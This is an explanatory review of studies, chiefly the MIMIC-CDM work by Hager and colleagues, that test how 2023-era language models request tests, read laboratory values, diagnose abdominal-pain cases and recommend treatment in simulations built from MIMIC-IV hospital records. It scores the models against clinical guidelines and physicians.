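# Guideline adherence and test ordering by language models in clinical environments built from hospital records

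## How hospital records are turned into tests of clinical decisions

A record-grounded environment is a simulation in which a language model works through the case of a real hospital patient. The model starts with the patient's complaint, requests examinations, blood tests and scans, and receives whatever the hospital documented at the time. When it stops requesting information, it names a diagnosis and usually proposes treatment. Researchers compare its choices with clinical guidelines and with recorded care, meaning the tests and treatments the patient's clinicians documented.

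In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built an early environment of this kind, MIMIC-CDM, from 2,400 admissions for abdominal pain. They knew of only one earlier analysis that had followed a model through the whole diagnostic workflow, and it used 36 hypothetical patients and prepared lists of answers.

### What an examination question leaves out

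Until then, researchers had mostly tested medical models on licensing-exam questions and published case challenges. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph, including examination findings and lab values, and asks for an answer from a list. Models do well at this. Hager and colleagues cite a GPT-4 score of about 90% on MedQA, a collection of 12,723 questions from the United States licensing exam.

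The writer of an exam question has already chosen which tests to order. If the question gives a value for lipase, an enzyme from the pancreas, the writer has decided that the pancreas was worth investigating, so the candidate doesn't have to. A candidate who knows what a high lipase means but would never have thought to measure it still earns full marks. The answer list helps further because it can contain a diagnosis that the candidate had not considered. A doctor in an emergency department, by contrast, has to work out which of many possible tests matter for a patient in pain.

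### The hospital record as raw material

To test what information a model requests, a researcher needs a stored answer for every reasonable request. Hospital records come fairly close to providing this. Most of the environments draw on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled the database from routine care. They removed names and other identifiers and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same offset, which hides the calendar dates but preserves the intervals between events.

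*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the 2024 release of the database, which covers 2008 to 2022 and holds records of about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospitalisations. MIMIC-CDM used an older release, which ended in 2019. Anyone who wants the data must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Hager and colleagues took that agreement to forbid sending records to an outside company's servers, so they tested only models they could download.

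The tests draw on six parts of an admission record. The history of present illness, the physical examination and the discharge diagnosis all come from the discharge summary, a long narrative of the hospital stay. Laboratory values are in a separate table, which also gives the lower and upper limits of the reference range, the range the laboratory reports as normal. Radiologists' reports are free text. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 2.3 million of them, along with about 332,000 discharge summaries. Procedures, such as the removal of an appendix, are recorded as billing codes. Hager and colleagues found that these codes often left out essential procedures, including operations, and had to recover the missing ones from the text of the discharge summaries.

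Hospitals keep records for care and billing, so researchers must edit them before using them as a test. A discharge summary covers the whole stay, so its account of the first hours can already contain the diagnosis. Radiology reports typically have a "findings" section, which describes the images, and an "impression" section, where the radiologist may name the disease. A diagnosis leak is text that discloses the answer before the model has requested anything. In *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*, Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024) tried to prevent leaks by dropping patients whose history named the disease, keeping only the findings section of each report, and blanking out any remaining mentions of the disease.

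### The request loop and its two conditions

A program first shows the model only its instructions and the patient's history of present illness. The model replies with a request, such as a physical examination, a named blood test, or a scan of a particular kind and body region. The program then searches the patient's record for a match. Models often use a different name for a test than the hospital did, so the program needs a dictionary of synonyms, including the names of panels such as "complete blood count" that cover a group of values. If the program finds a match, it adds the recorded result to the conversation. If the patient's clinicians never ordered the test, the program reports that it has no result and prompts the model to make a different request.

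The model then chooses again between making another request and giving a final diagnosis. It decides when to stop, and that decision is a large part of what researchers want to observe. Later systems keep this loop but implement it differently. For instance, *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model give a probability for each available action, and the system then follows a fixed rule and carries out the most probable one.

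In the sequential condition, the model must request each further piece of information before diagnosing. In the full-information condition, the same model receives all the relevant findings for the same patient at once and only has to diagnose. Hager and colleagues compare the model's role in the full-information condition to that of a colleague who gives a second opinion after the work-up.

Running both conditions on the same patients gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses when it has to request information. In MIMIC-CDM, all three models that could manage both conditions were less accurate in the sequential one. The estimate is rough partly because the researchers used guidelines to decide which laboratory values to include in the full-information bundle, which spares the model some sorting of results as well as the ordering of tests. The sequential condition also requires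 the model to keep to a set format over a long exchange, so a drop in accuracy can come from poor choice of tests or from losing track of the exchange.

### Four diseases that begin with the same complaint

MIMIC-CDM and several of its successors include the same four diseases. All four bring people to the emergency department with abdominal pain, and standard tests distinguish them well. The table takes its groups of blood tests from Hager and colleagues. Its imaging tests are mostly the ones that each diagnosis depends on, according to Bao and colleagues' reading of the guidelines.

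| Disease | What is inflamed, and where it usually hurts | Blood tests | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | The appendix, a narrow pouch at the start of the large intestine; lower right | Signs of inflammation, such as white cell count and C-reactive protein | CT (some guidelines put ultrasound first) |
| Cholecystitis | The gallbladder, usually because a gallstone blocks its outlet; upper right | Signs of inflammation; liver and gallbladder values | Ultrasound |
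| Diverticulitis | Small pouches that have formed in the wall of the colon; often lower left | Signs of inflammation | CT |
| Pancreatitis | The pancreas; upper abdomen, often through to the back | Lipase and amylase; values that show severity | Secondary, since the diagnosis rests on blood tests |

Physical examination comes first, and every guideline that Hager and colleagues used treats it as essential. For cholecystitis, the examiner presses below the right ribs and looks for Murphy's sign, in which the patient catches their breath in pain.

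No single finding is enough to diagnose cholecystitis. *2020 World Society of Emergency Surgery updated guidelines* (Pisano, Allievi and colleagues, 2020) reports positive likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more often a finding appears in people with the disease than in people without it. Murphy's sign had a ratio of 2.8, with a margin of error so wide that the sign may have no diagnostic value, and no other sign or blood test in the same analysis exceeded 1.6. In one study of more than 1,300 patients, history, examination and laboratory tests together reached 25.7. Ultrasound, the preferred first scan, misses roughly one case in five.

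### What a guideline is, and how far it binds

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a professional body draws up for one disease. For the cholecystitis guideline, working groups of the World Society of Emergency Surgery framed key questions, searched the literature and drafted statements. They graded the evidence behind each statement from very low to high and marked each recommendation as strong or weak. An audience at the society's 2019 congress then voted, and consensus required 70% agreement.

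Doctors may depart from a guideline, and Pisano and colleagues describe theirs as an aid to decisions that doesn't replace the surgeon's judgement. They strongly recommend against relying on a single finding, based on high-quality evidence. They also suggest combining history, examination, blood tests and imaging, but this recommendation is weak and based on very low-quality evidence, and they say the best combination is unknown.

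In this literature, guideline adherence means how well a model's tests or treatments agree with a published guideline, as a given study scores it. A study has to turn graded advice into a checklist, which doesn't record that some recommendations are only weak suggestions. It also has to choose a guideline. Hager and colleagues describe theirs as exclusively American, yet three of the four in their reference list come from the World Society of Emergency Surgery (WSES). For diverticulitis they used an American society's guideline, although the WSES had published its own in the same year (Sartelli, Weber and colleagues, *2020 update of the WSES guidelines*, 2020).

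For appendicitis, the choice of guideline can change whether an agent's test ordering counts as adherent. Di Saverio, Podda and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis and treatment of acute appendicitis*, list the role of imaging among the major controversies. According to the review *Imaging in Acute Abdominal Emergencies*, their guideline recommends ultrasound first for patients at intermediate risk, and CT or MRI only if the ultrasound is inconclusive. Some high-risk patients under 40 may go to surgery without a scan. Bao and colleagues, however, treat CT as the guideline-recommended test for appendicitis. An agent that confirmed the disease by ultrasound and ordered no further imaging would follow Di Saverio, Podda and colleagues' guideline but fall short of Bao and colleagues' standard.

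### One patient, two work-ups

In an invented example, a patient arrives after a day of steady upper abdominal pain with vomiting. The history mentions gallstones found some years ago. The model cannot yet see the rest of the record, which contains a moderately raised white cell count, a lipase of 1,840 units per litre (reference range 0 to 60), and an ultrasound report describing gallstones in a thin-walled gallbladder with no fluid around it. The discharge diagnosis is pancreatitis.

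In the first run, the model requests the physical examination, which shows that the upper abdomen is tender and Murphy's sign is absent. It then requests a complete blood count, liver values and lipase. The lipase is about thirty times the upper limit of normal, which suggests pancreatitis. Because the patient's known gallstones could also have inflamed the gallbladder, the model requests an ultrasound, and the report shows stones without signs of inflammation. The model diagnoses pancreatitis and recommends fluids, pain relief and monitoring.

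The second run also begins with the examination and the blood count, which shows a raised white cell count, a sign of inflammation. Together with pain in the upper abdomen and a history of gallstones, this is reasonable evidence of cholecystitis. The model orders no more tests and recommends antibiotics and removal of the gallbladder. It never requests the lipase result, which was available in the record.

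When Bao and colleagues withheld lipase and amylase results from their own agent, its diagnostic accuracy on real pancreatitis admissions fell by 54 percentage points. Withholding either the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference.

### Four separate failures

In the second run, the model wrongly diagnosed cholecystitis before requesting the tests needed to support that diagnosis. Skipping the tests would have been a failure even if the diagnosis had been right, but a study that scored only accuracy would then have missed it. Researchers therefore have to score the test requests separately, which they can do only in the sequential condition, where the model requests tests.

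A model can also order the right test and misread the result. For example, it might request lipase, receive a value of 1,840 with a reference range of 0 to 60, and treat the result as normal. A checklist of tests ordered would miss this error. Researchers can test for it separately by showing the model a single value with its reference range and asking whether the value is below, within or above the range. This requires no medical knowledge because the model only has to compare numbers.

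A model can make the right diagnosis and still recommend inadequate treatment. If it recommends only pain relief for pancreatitis, for example, it leaves out fluids and monitoring, which are the core of the care. Hager and colleagues scored treatment only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly, since a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to the wrong treatment. They used guidelines to judge treatments that everyone with the disease should receive. Other treatments, especially operations, depend on the patient, so for those they checked what the patient's own surgeons had done.

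The remaining failure is order sensitivity, in which the diagnosis changes when the same findings arrive in a different order. For example, a model given the invented patient's whole file at once might diagnose a gallbladder problem if the ultrasound is at the top, but pancreatitis if the lipase is. To test for this, researchers keep the history first and present the other three blocks (examination, laboratory values, imaging) in all six possible orders. The test should use the full-information condition, because in the sequential condition the model picks its own order, and a different order usually means different evidence.

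## The MIMIC-CDM study: 2,400 abdominal pain cases and diagnostic accuracy

Hager and colleagues prepared the same 2,400 hospital cases in two versions, MIMIC-CDM for the sequential condition and MIMIC-CDM-FI for the full-information condition. They compared the models with doctors only on MIMIC-CDM-FI.

### Selecting the patients

The team first searched the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV for appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. A code doesn't show why a patient came to hospital, since someone admitted for another illness can develop pancreatitis weeks into a stay. So the researchers checked the discharge summaries by hand and kept a patient only if one of the four diseases was listed first among the discharge diagnoses. They also removed anyone who had more than one of the four.

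The team dropped patients whose history named the disease. Most of them had come from another hospital, so the Boston record lacked their first emergency tests. The remaining patients also needed a physical examination, laboratory results and at least one abdominal scan on file. That left 957 patients with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis, 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis. According to Hager (2024), in *Reporting Summary*, the team didn't set the total of 2,400 in advance but included every case that passed the filters.

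Every patient in the dataset has one of four known diseases and a fairly complete work-up, so the cases are tidier than those in an emergency department.

### What the record offers

The dataset holds 138,788 laboratory results from 480 tests, plus 4,403 microbiology results. It also has 5,959 radiology reports, including 1,836 for abdominal CT scans and 1,325 for abdominal ultrasounds. Many emergency tests took place a few hours before the admission officially began, and MIMIC-IV doesn't link them to any hospital stay, so Hager and colleagues added tests from the 24 hours before each admission if they belonged to no other admission.

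When the hospital repeated a blood test during the stay, the researchers kept only the first value, to show the patient's condition before treatment had changed it. But this means that a patient whose white cell count was normal on arrival and rose overnight has a normal count in the dataset. Hager and colleagues considered returning the most abnormal value, or successive values on repeated requests, but worried that results from different days would conflict. They did allow successive reports for scans, so a model can read a later scan report alongside blood results from the first hours.

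The findings section of a radiology report can come close to a diagnosis even without the radiologist's conclusion. For appendicitis, 791 of 957 radiology reports directly describe the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. The researchers replaced any remaining mention of the disease with three underscores, which MIMIC-IV also uses for names and ages.

De-identification also deprived the models of the patient's age, a useful clue that an emergency doctor would have before asking any questions. Hager and colleagues report a median age of 36 for appendicitis and 59 or 60 for the other three diseases.

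### The rules of the environment

The instructions require the model to begin each reply with a "thought" about the evidence so far. The model then either requests one of three actions (physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging) and gives details, or gives a final diagnosis and a treatment. If the model starts to write the result of its own request, the program cuts the text off there so that the model doesn't invent one.

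A request for a physical examination returns the whole examination, even if the model requested only one part of the body. For laboratory tests, the team extended the dictionary of names during trial runs until the program recognised every request. The model receives results only for the tests it requested. The program matches imaging requests using keywords for the type of scan and the body region. It files a few rare scans under a broader heading, so a request for an MRI can return an MRCP, a specialised MRI of the bile and pancreatic ducts. If the patient had several scans of the same kind, repeated requests return the reports one at a time, starting with the earliest.

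The program returns "NA" when it finds no match for a laboratory test. If a requested scan is missing, it suggests another type of imaging. If the model requests an action that doesn't exist, the program returns a list of the three valid actions and a reminder that the model can also give a diagnosis.

Hager and colleagues published an example with a synthetic patient, a woman with three days of pain in the lower right abdomen. The model, WizardLM, requested the physical examination, several groups of blood and urine tests, and then an ultrasound. The program replied that no ultrasound was available. WizardLM treated this reply as a sign that ultrasound was unsuitable for the case and requested a CT scan instead, which showed a dilated, inflamed appendix. It then tried to order an appendectomy with a "Surgery" action, which the environment doesn't have. After a reminder of the valid actions,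 it diagnosed appendicitis and recommended the operation.

The final diagnosis was correct, but WizardLM misinterpreted the patient's vital signs, which an accuracy score would miss. It described a blood pressure of 104/69 as slightly elevated, which it isn't, and did not comment on a pulse of 44, which is slow.

Hager and colleagues defend refusing a model's requests for tests that are not on file. They argue that the record contains everything the hospital gathered, so it should contain enough for a diagnosis, and that a useful system should still work when a scanner is unavailable. This is reasonable for judging whether a model can reach a diagnosis from the record. It is less fair to a model that would have reached the same diagnosis with different tests, because the record holds only the results of the tests the clinicians ordered.

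### Working within 4,096 tokens

All the models had a limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), or about 2,400 words. This limit covered the instructions, the patient's history, the test results and the model's own replies. The relevant information for one patient averaged 2,080 tokens, but the longest case had 15,023.

When a conversation neared the model's context limit, the program prompted the model to summarise each result it had received, then replaced the originals with the summaries. It left the instructions and patient history unchanged. If the conversation was still too long after every result had been summarised, the program forced the model to give a diagnosis and treatment. Some premature diagnoses may therefore be due to the context limits of the time rather than the model stopping on its own.

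Removing summarisation lowered average accuracy in the sequential condition by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy on diverticulitis by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

In the full-information condition, the file included every abdominal imaging report. If the file was too long, the model summarised these reports one by one, and then all of them at once. In rare cases, the program cut words from the end of the imaging summary to leave room for a diagnosis.

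### How the diagnosis was scored

The program searched the model's final diagnosis for the patient's disease. If the model named several diseases, only the first counted. The researchers also accepted other phrasings that combined the right organ with a suitable description, such as "perforated gallbladder" for cholecystitis, but rejected "gallbladder disease vs perforated appendix".

Some of the accepted phrasings listed in Hager and colleagues' supplement are generous. Those for cholecystitis include "acute biliary colic", which is pain from a gallstone and need not involve inflammation, and cholangitis, which is an infection of the bile ducts.

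Accuracy for each disease is the share of its patients whom the model diagnosed correctly. Overall accuracy is the unweighted average across the four diseases, so the 257 diverticulitis patients count as much as the 957 with appendicitis. Hager and colleagues chose this measure because the dataset's mix of diseases differs from that of a real emergency department, and measures that depend on false positives could mislead.

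A model can therefore diagnose a disease too often without directly lowering its accuracy for that disease. With full information, WizardLM identified 73.8% of the pancreatitis patients, its second-best result, but about 36% of the patients it labelled with pancreatitis had one of the other three diseases. A doctor who received that diagnosis from the model would also want to know the 36% figure.

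### Why every model came from Llama 2

The ban on sending records to outside servers ruled out ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Hager and colleagues also objected to ChatGPT because its developers trained it partly on user conversations, and some users may have pasted in MIMIC records without knowing the rules. The model could therefore have been trained on the test cases. Google turned down the team's repeated requests for access to Med-PaLM.

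The researchers wanted a downloadable model that accepted at least 4,096 tokens and did well on medical questions. The leading candidate was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 58.4% on the MedQA licensing questions, compared with 53.6% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The team tested five models that developers had built from it.

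Three of the five models were general-purpose: Meta's Llama 2 Chat; OASST, which volunteers helped train through the Open Assistant project; and Microsoft's WizardLM. The other two, Clinical Camel and Meditron, had extra medical training, which for Meditron included clinical guidelines. To fit each model onto a single graphics card, the researchers used compressed copies that stored the model's numbers at lower precision.

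The models tested were from 2023 and were not the strongest of that year. GPT-4 scored more than 30 points higher than Llama 2 on the same licensing questions. The results don't show how GPT-4 would have handled the cases, and they are an even weaker guide to models released since. Other researchers have run newer systems on the same patients, and a public leaderboard, *MIMIC Clinical Decision Making*, lists scores for both versions of the dataset.

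The two medical models took part only in the full-information condition. They had little instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to carry out a new task from a description of it, and both produced nonsensical, repetitive text when they had to request tests in a set format. Yet with full information, Clinical Camel had the highest average accuracy of the five models, at 73%, compared with 68% for OASST, the best general-purpose model.

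### Four physicians and 80 patients

To compare the models with doctors, Hager and colleagues drew 20 patients at random from each disease group and recruited four internal medicine physicians with emergency department experience. Three were residents in Munich with two, three and four years of experience, and the fourth was a senior hospitalist in Delaware with 29 years.

Each doctor received the full information for every patient as a PDF and named the main disease. To keep the doctors from noticing that the same four diseases recurred, the researchers mixed in 20 patients with other conditions, such as gastritis and hernia. These extra patients didn't count towards the scores. The German doctors were unfamiliar with American medical abbreviations, so the researchers wrote them out in those doctors' copies. They left the abbreviations in the text given to the models, which did worse when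 the abbreviations were written out.

In Hager and colleagues' study, the doctors correctly diagnosed an average of 89% of the 80 patients. The German residents averaged 87.5% and the American hospitalist scored 92.5%. The five models averaged between 64% and 73%, 16 to 25 points below the doctors' average. Most of the models did about as well on appendicitis as the doctors, three of whom diagnosed all 20 patients correctly. Cholecystitis and diverticulitis accounted for much of the gap.

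Meditron did particularly badly on cholecystitis because it diagnosed most of those patients with only "gallstones". Marking this wrong was defensible, because many people have gallstones without inflammation, and the inflammation is what makes cholecystitis urgent. But the distinction was small, since "acute biliary colic" would have been accepted and doesn't mention inflammation either.

Medical training brought little clear benefit to the two specialist models, Clinical Camel and Meditron. Clinical Camel did better than Llama 2 Chat, but its leads over OASST and WizardLM were small enough to be due to chance. Meditron did not significantly outperform any of the three.

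### How much the physician comparison can support

The researchers ran each model 20 times on the 80 patients, with different random settings, and found that every model scored lower than the doctors by a statistically significant amount. Repeating the runs reduces the noise in a model's answers but doesn't add patients or doctors. A score of 73% on 80 patients has a margin of error of about 10 points either way from the choice of patients alone, and within a single disease group one patient changes a score by 5 points.

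A gap of 16 points or more is still hard to attribute to chance, especially since all five models scored lower than the doctors, but its exact size is much less certain. The test conditions probably didn't favour the doctors either, because three of the four were residents reading case notes in a foreign language, from a country with somewhat different guidelines.

The sample is too small to support conclusions about doctors in general or about the effect of seniority. The American hospitalist's lead over the German residents was four patients out of 80, and the hospitalist was the only senior doctor and the only American in the study. Hager and colleagues suggest experience, language and national guidelines as possible reasons, but the study can't separate these with only one hospitalist. They acknowledge that more clinicians and patients would give a fuller picture.

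A more important limit for studying test ordering is that the doctors worked only in the full-information condition. They never had to request tests from the program, so the study has no human score to compare with the models' results in the sequential condition. The records show which tests the treating clinicians ordered, but those clinicians saw the patients in person and could order any test the hospital offered.

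### What happened when the models had to ask

Llama 2 Chat's average accuracy fell from 58.8% with full information to 45.5% in the sequential condition, OASST's from 67.8% to 54.9%, and WizardLM's from 65.1% to 53.9%. The table combines the full-information results in Hager and colleagues' supplement with the sequential results in the main article. Each cell gives the percentage of correct diagnoses with full information, then in the sequential condition.

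| Model | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 95.1 → 74.6 | 48.1 → 33.8 | 44.0 → 34.2 | 48.0 → 39.2 |
| OASST | 96.9 → 82.0 | 61.4 → 48.0 | 48.2 → 45.5 | 64.5 → 44.1 |
| WizardLM | 96.5 → 78.4 | 37.4 → 47.4 | 52.9 → 44.4 | 73.8 → 45.5 |

The averages hide large differences between diseases. The models diagnosed nearly all appendicitis cases correctly when they had the full file, but missed roughly a fifth to a quarter when they had to request the information themselves. Imaging reports describing a swollen appendix were on file, but the models often gave a diagnosis without requesting any abdominal imaging. WizardLM's accuracy on pancreatitis dropped by 28 points. Failure to order pancreatic enzyme tests explains part of the weak results on that disease, at least for OASST.

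By contrast, WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 10 points when it had to choose its own tests, so having to request information doesn't always lower accuracy. The full file probably contained too much for the model to handle, since WizardLM also did better on these patients when it received only the history and the imaging reports.

The models' accuracy is somewhat higher when calculated over all patients than when averaged across the four diseases, because appendicitis was both the easiest disease to diagnose and the most common. In the sequential condition, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed about 51% of the 2,400 patients correctly, OASST 60% and WizardLM 59%.

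Part of the fall in accuracy may come from differences in the instructions. With full information, the model had to give only the most severe disease, while in the sequential condition it also had to write out its reasoning and propose a treatment.

### Instruction errors and invented tools

The models often failed to follow the required reply format. In the sequential condition, they made an error in how they requested an action once every two to four patients and requested a nonexistent tool once every two to five patients. They made errors in the format of the final diagnosis once every three to five patients. With full information, when the models only had to name a disease, WizardLM rarely made this mistake, but Llama 2 Chat made it for almost every patient.

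Many of these errors were clinically harmless. A model might write "Order labs" when the format required the name of the action and a separate line for the tests, or add an unrequested explanation to a correct diagnosis. The program recorded the error but still supplied the information if it could identify the request. Hospital software that requires an exact format might not accept such responses, and Hager and colleagues conclude that staff would have to check the output constantly.

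The invented tools are more mixed. One of Hager and colleagues' examples is "Consider the evidence", which isn't a test and belongs in the model's written reasoning. Another is "Consult specialist", which an emergency doctor with a possible surgical case might well do. The environment had no specialist, so it counted the request as an invention. The error rate therefore shows that the models strayed from the options in their instructions, but not that their requests were medically unreasonable. The failed request and the program's reminder also took up space in a conversation of 4,096 tokens, which left less room for test results.

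## Skipped tests, misread laboratory values and missing treatments in MIMIC-CDM

Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM were the three models that could work in the sequential condition. Hager and colleagues scored their test requests, reading of results and treatment advice, as well as their diagnostic accuracy.

### Turning four guidelines into a checklist

All four guidelines recommend a physical examination, preferably before anything else, so the researchers expected the models to request one for every patient. They sorted the blood tests that each guideline calls for into categories, and a model earned credit for a category if it requested at least one test in it, by name or as part of a panel. The researchers also recorded which scans the models requested, but they didn't penalize a model for requesting none, because doctors vary in how they use imaging.

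The table shows the blood test categories that Hager and colleagues list in their supplement.

| Category | Tests that earn credit | Necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation | White cell count, C-reactive protein | All four diseases |
| Gallbladder | Bilirubin, gamma-glutamyltransferase | Cholecystitis |
| Liver | The liver enzymes ALT and AST | Cholecystitis |
| Pancreatic enzymes | Lipase, amylase | Pancreatitis |
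| Severity of pancreatitis | Haematocrit, urea nitrogen, triglycerides, calcium, potassium | Pancreatitis |

This standard is lenient. A complete blood count includes the white cell count and the haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), so one request earns credit for both inflammation and pancreatitis severity. A liver panel normally includes bilirubin and both liver enzymes, which covers the two extra categories for cholecystitis. Lipase and amylase aren't in either panel, so a model has to request one of them separately. A model that ordered a complete blood count, a liver panel and lipase for every patient would satisfy the whole checklist for all four diseases.

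The severity category has a different purpose from the others. The pancreatitis guideline that Hager and colleagues used covers the management of severe cases. A haematocrit or calcium value helps a doctor judge how dangerous a case is but does little to establish that the patient has pancreatitis.

The models' instructions didn't mention guidelines or the checklist. They told the model to reach a correct diagnosis and give treatment advice, but left the choice of tests open. The scores therefore measure how closely a model followed the guidelines without being told to.

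### Which tests the models skipped

Llama 2 Chat requested a physical examination for 98.1% of patients, nearly always as its first action. OASST requested one for 87.7% and WizardLM for only 63.9%, so WizardLM skipped the examination for roughly 870 of the 2,400 patients. OASST requested the examination first for 79.8% of patients and WizardLM for 53.1%.

Requesting a physical examination was easy to get right in this environment because it was listed first among only three available actions. Llama 2 Chat scored well on this request but had the lowest overall diagnostic accuracy of the three models.

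None of the models consistently requested the necessary blood tests. OASST came closest, requesting a test for inflammation in 93.3% of appendicitis cases and 87.2% of diverticulitis cases. But it requested lipase or amylase, the main basis for diagnosing pancreatitis, in only 56.5% of the 538 pancreatitis cases, which left about 234 without either result. It requested a severity test in 76.2% of them. A complete blood count counted as a severity test, so OASST must not have requested one in nearly a quarter of the pancreatitis cases.

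OASST diagnosed only 44.1% of the pancreatitis patients correctly, and skipped enzyme tests can't fully explain this low accuracy. The model requested the enzymes for more patients than it diagnosed correctly, so it misdiagnosed at least 12% of the pancreatitis patients despite requesting an enzyme test for them.

The patients' own doctors had ordered tests from every necessary category in every case. This comparison somewhat favours the doctors, because a lipase test on the second day of the stay would count for them, whereas a model can't order more tests after it gives its diagnosis.

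The models also often gave a diagnosis without requesting an abdominal scan, although every patient had at least one on file. Imaging was the most useful information for the models in every disease except pancreatitis. Hager and colleagues suggest that not requesting these scans partly explains the models' low accuracy.

### Labelling a value as low, normal or high

The researchers tested how well the model read laboratory results separately from the diagnostic task. The instructions described the model as a hospital laboratory's technical assistant who was good at interpreting numbers, and asked it to label each value with the word "low", "normal" or "high".

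For example, a model might receive a white cell count of 16.8 with a reference range of 4.0 to 11.0. The correct answer is "high" because 16.8 is above 11.0. Hager and colleagues say that anyone with basic numeracy should get every item right.

| Model | Low values labelled correctly | High values labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

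Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time. Llama 2 Chat did worse than that on low values, and WizardLM did worse on high values. This can happen simply because a model gives another label more often. For example, a model that always answered "normal" would get every low and high value wrong, even though it got all the normal values right.

A fairer comparison with chance uses all three labels together. Suppose a model ignores the numbers and answers "low" 20% of the time, "normal" 50% and "high" 30%. It will then label about 20% of low values, 50% of normal values and 30% of high values correctly. These three accuracies add up to about 100% however often the model gives each answer.

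OASST's scores on low and high values alone add up to 147%, so it was clearly using the numbers. Llama 2 Chat's add up to 77% and WizardLM's to 70%, so to beat a model that ignored the numbers, they had to label more than about 23% and 30% of normal values correctly, respectively. They probably did, since Hager and colleagues report that the models were especially poor on abnormal values. This is still a very low standard for comparing two or three numbers, and doctors most need to notice the abnormal values.

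The models had to answer the test in one word, so they could not write out their reasoning first. In the published example with the synthetic patient, WizardLM could do so, and it correctly described a white cell count of 16.8 as elevated even though the program gave no reference range. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can fail at labelling isolated values and still recognise a familiar abnormality in a patient's case. However, removing normal results from the full file generally improved the models' diagnoses, which suggests that they did have trouble picking out the abnormal ones.

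### How newer models handle laboratory values

These percentages describe models from 2023, so they can't serve as estimates for current systems. Later studies have tested related skills, and the most closely related one found that models still had trouble comparing values.

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) introduces ClinicNumRobBench, a set of 1,624 questions about patient measurements. The questions cover four types of numerical operation and present the measurements in three formats. Tests of 17 models found persistent weaknesses in comparing and combining values. The models' performance also depended strongly on how clinical notes presented the measurements. Extra medical training sometimes appeared to make numeracy worse, so a hospital can't assume that a specialist model will read its laboratory results more reliably.

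The questions in ClinicNumRobBench are synthetically constructed and test more than whether a model can tell if a single value is within its range. The benchmark is a good reason to keep testing this skill, but its results don't show how often models misread single values in environments built from hospital records.

A model can also read a result correctly and then fail to mention it. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a test in which a model was asked to analyse laboratory findings from published cases and relate them to the patient's symptoms. The model identified most of the results but often failed to highlight the abnormal values that mattered most. For one patient with adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer, it left out a markedly raised lactate, which can be a sign that tissues lack oxygen. This task is closer to a real work-up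 than one-word labelling is, because the model has to decide which of many results deserve attention. These individual cases don't establish how common the failure is in current models.

Models have done better on some questions about what a laboratory value means. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) used 99 questions about eight common blood tests, including C-reactive protein and albumin. The questions were split equally among associations, the effects of an intervention, and what would have happened under different circumstances. Both models tested, one of them OpenAI's o1, performed well on the intervention questions. But a model could correctly explain what makes C-reactive protein rise and still mislabel a particular value, so these results don't show that the problem with reference ranges is solved.

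Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested three more recent models, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 100 written teaching cases each from laboratory medicine. Two blinded experts rated the answers for diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety. The interpretation rating is useful for judging an answer as a whole, but it can't replace a count of misread values, because an expert might give a good rating to an answer that misreads a minor result.

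### Which patients counted in the treatment score

Hager and colleagues took essential treatments from the guidelines, including antibiotics and "support", which meant fluids, pain relief or monitoring. For appendicitis, cholecystitis and diverticulitis, a model earned credit for support if it mentioned any one of these three. For pancreatitis, where support is the main treatment, it had to mention all three.

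A model's score for an operation covered only the patients who had undergone that operation and whom the model had diagnosed correctly. Of the 957 patients with appendicitis, for example, 808 had an appendectomy (removal of the appendix). Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 603 of those 808 and recommended the operation for 97.5% of the 603, or about 588 people.

Of the 808 patients who had the operation, about 73% received both the correct diagnosis and the recommendation for surgery from Llama 2 Chat. Among those it diagnosed correctly, the model recommended surgery 97.5% of the time. Excluding misdiagnosed patients helps separate errors in treatment from errors in diagnosis, but the higher figure overstates how well the model would have served the patients. The 73% figure is the better measure of the whole process.

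The rule also excludes the 149 appendicitis patients with no recorded appendectomy, so Llama 2 Chat could have recommended surgery for all of them without lowering its score. A model that recommended an appendectomy every time it diagnosed appendicitis would score 100%. The score can therefore be used to find missing operations but not unnecessary ones.

Comparisons between models also need care, because each model's score is based on a different set of patients. A model that correctly diagnoses only the most obvious cases may be scored on easier treatment decisions than one that also recognises less typical cases.

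### Treatments the models left out

The models nearly always recommended the best-known treatment for a disease but often omitted the others. The table shows the percentage of eligible, correctly diagnosed patients for whom each model recommended each treatment.

| Disease and treatment | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis: appendectomy | 97.5 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Appendicitis: antibiotics | 8.5 | 26.0 | 6.0 |
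| Appendicitis: support | 4.3 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Diverticulitis: antibiotics | 88.6 | 97.4 | 86.0 |
| Diverticulitis: later colonoscopy | 4.5 | 18.8 | 9.6 |
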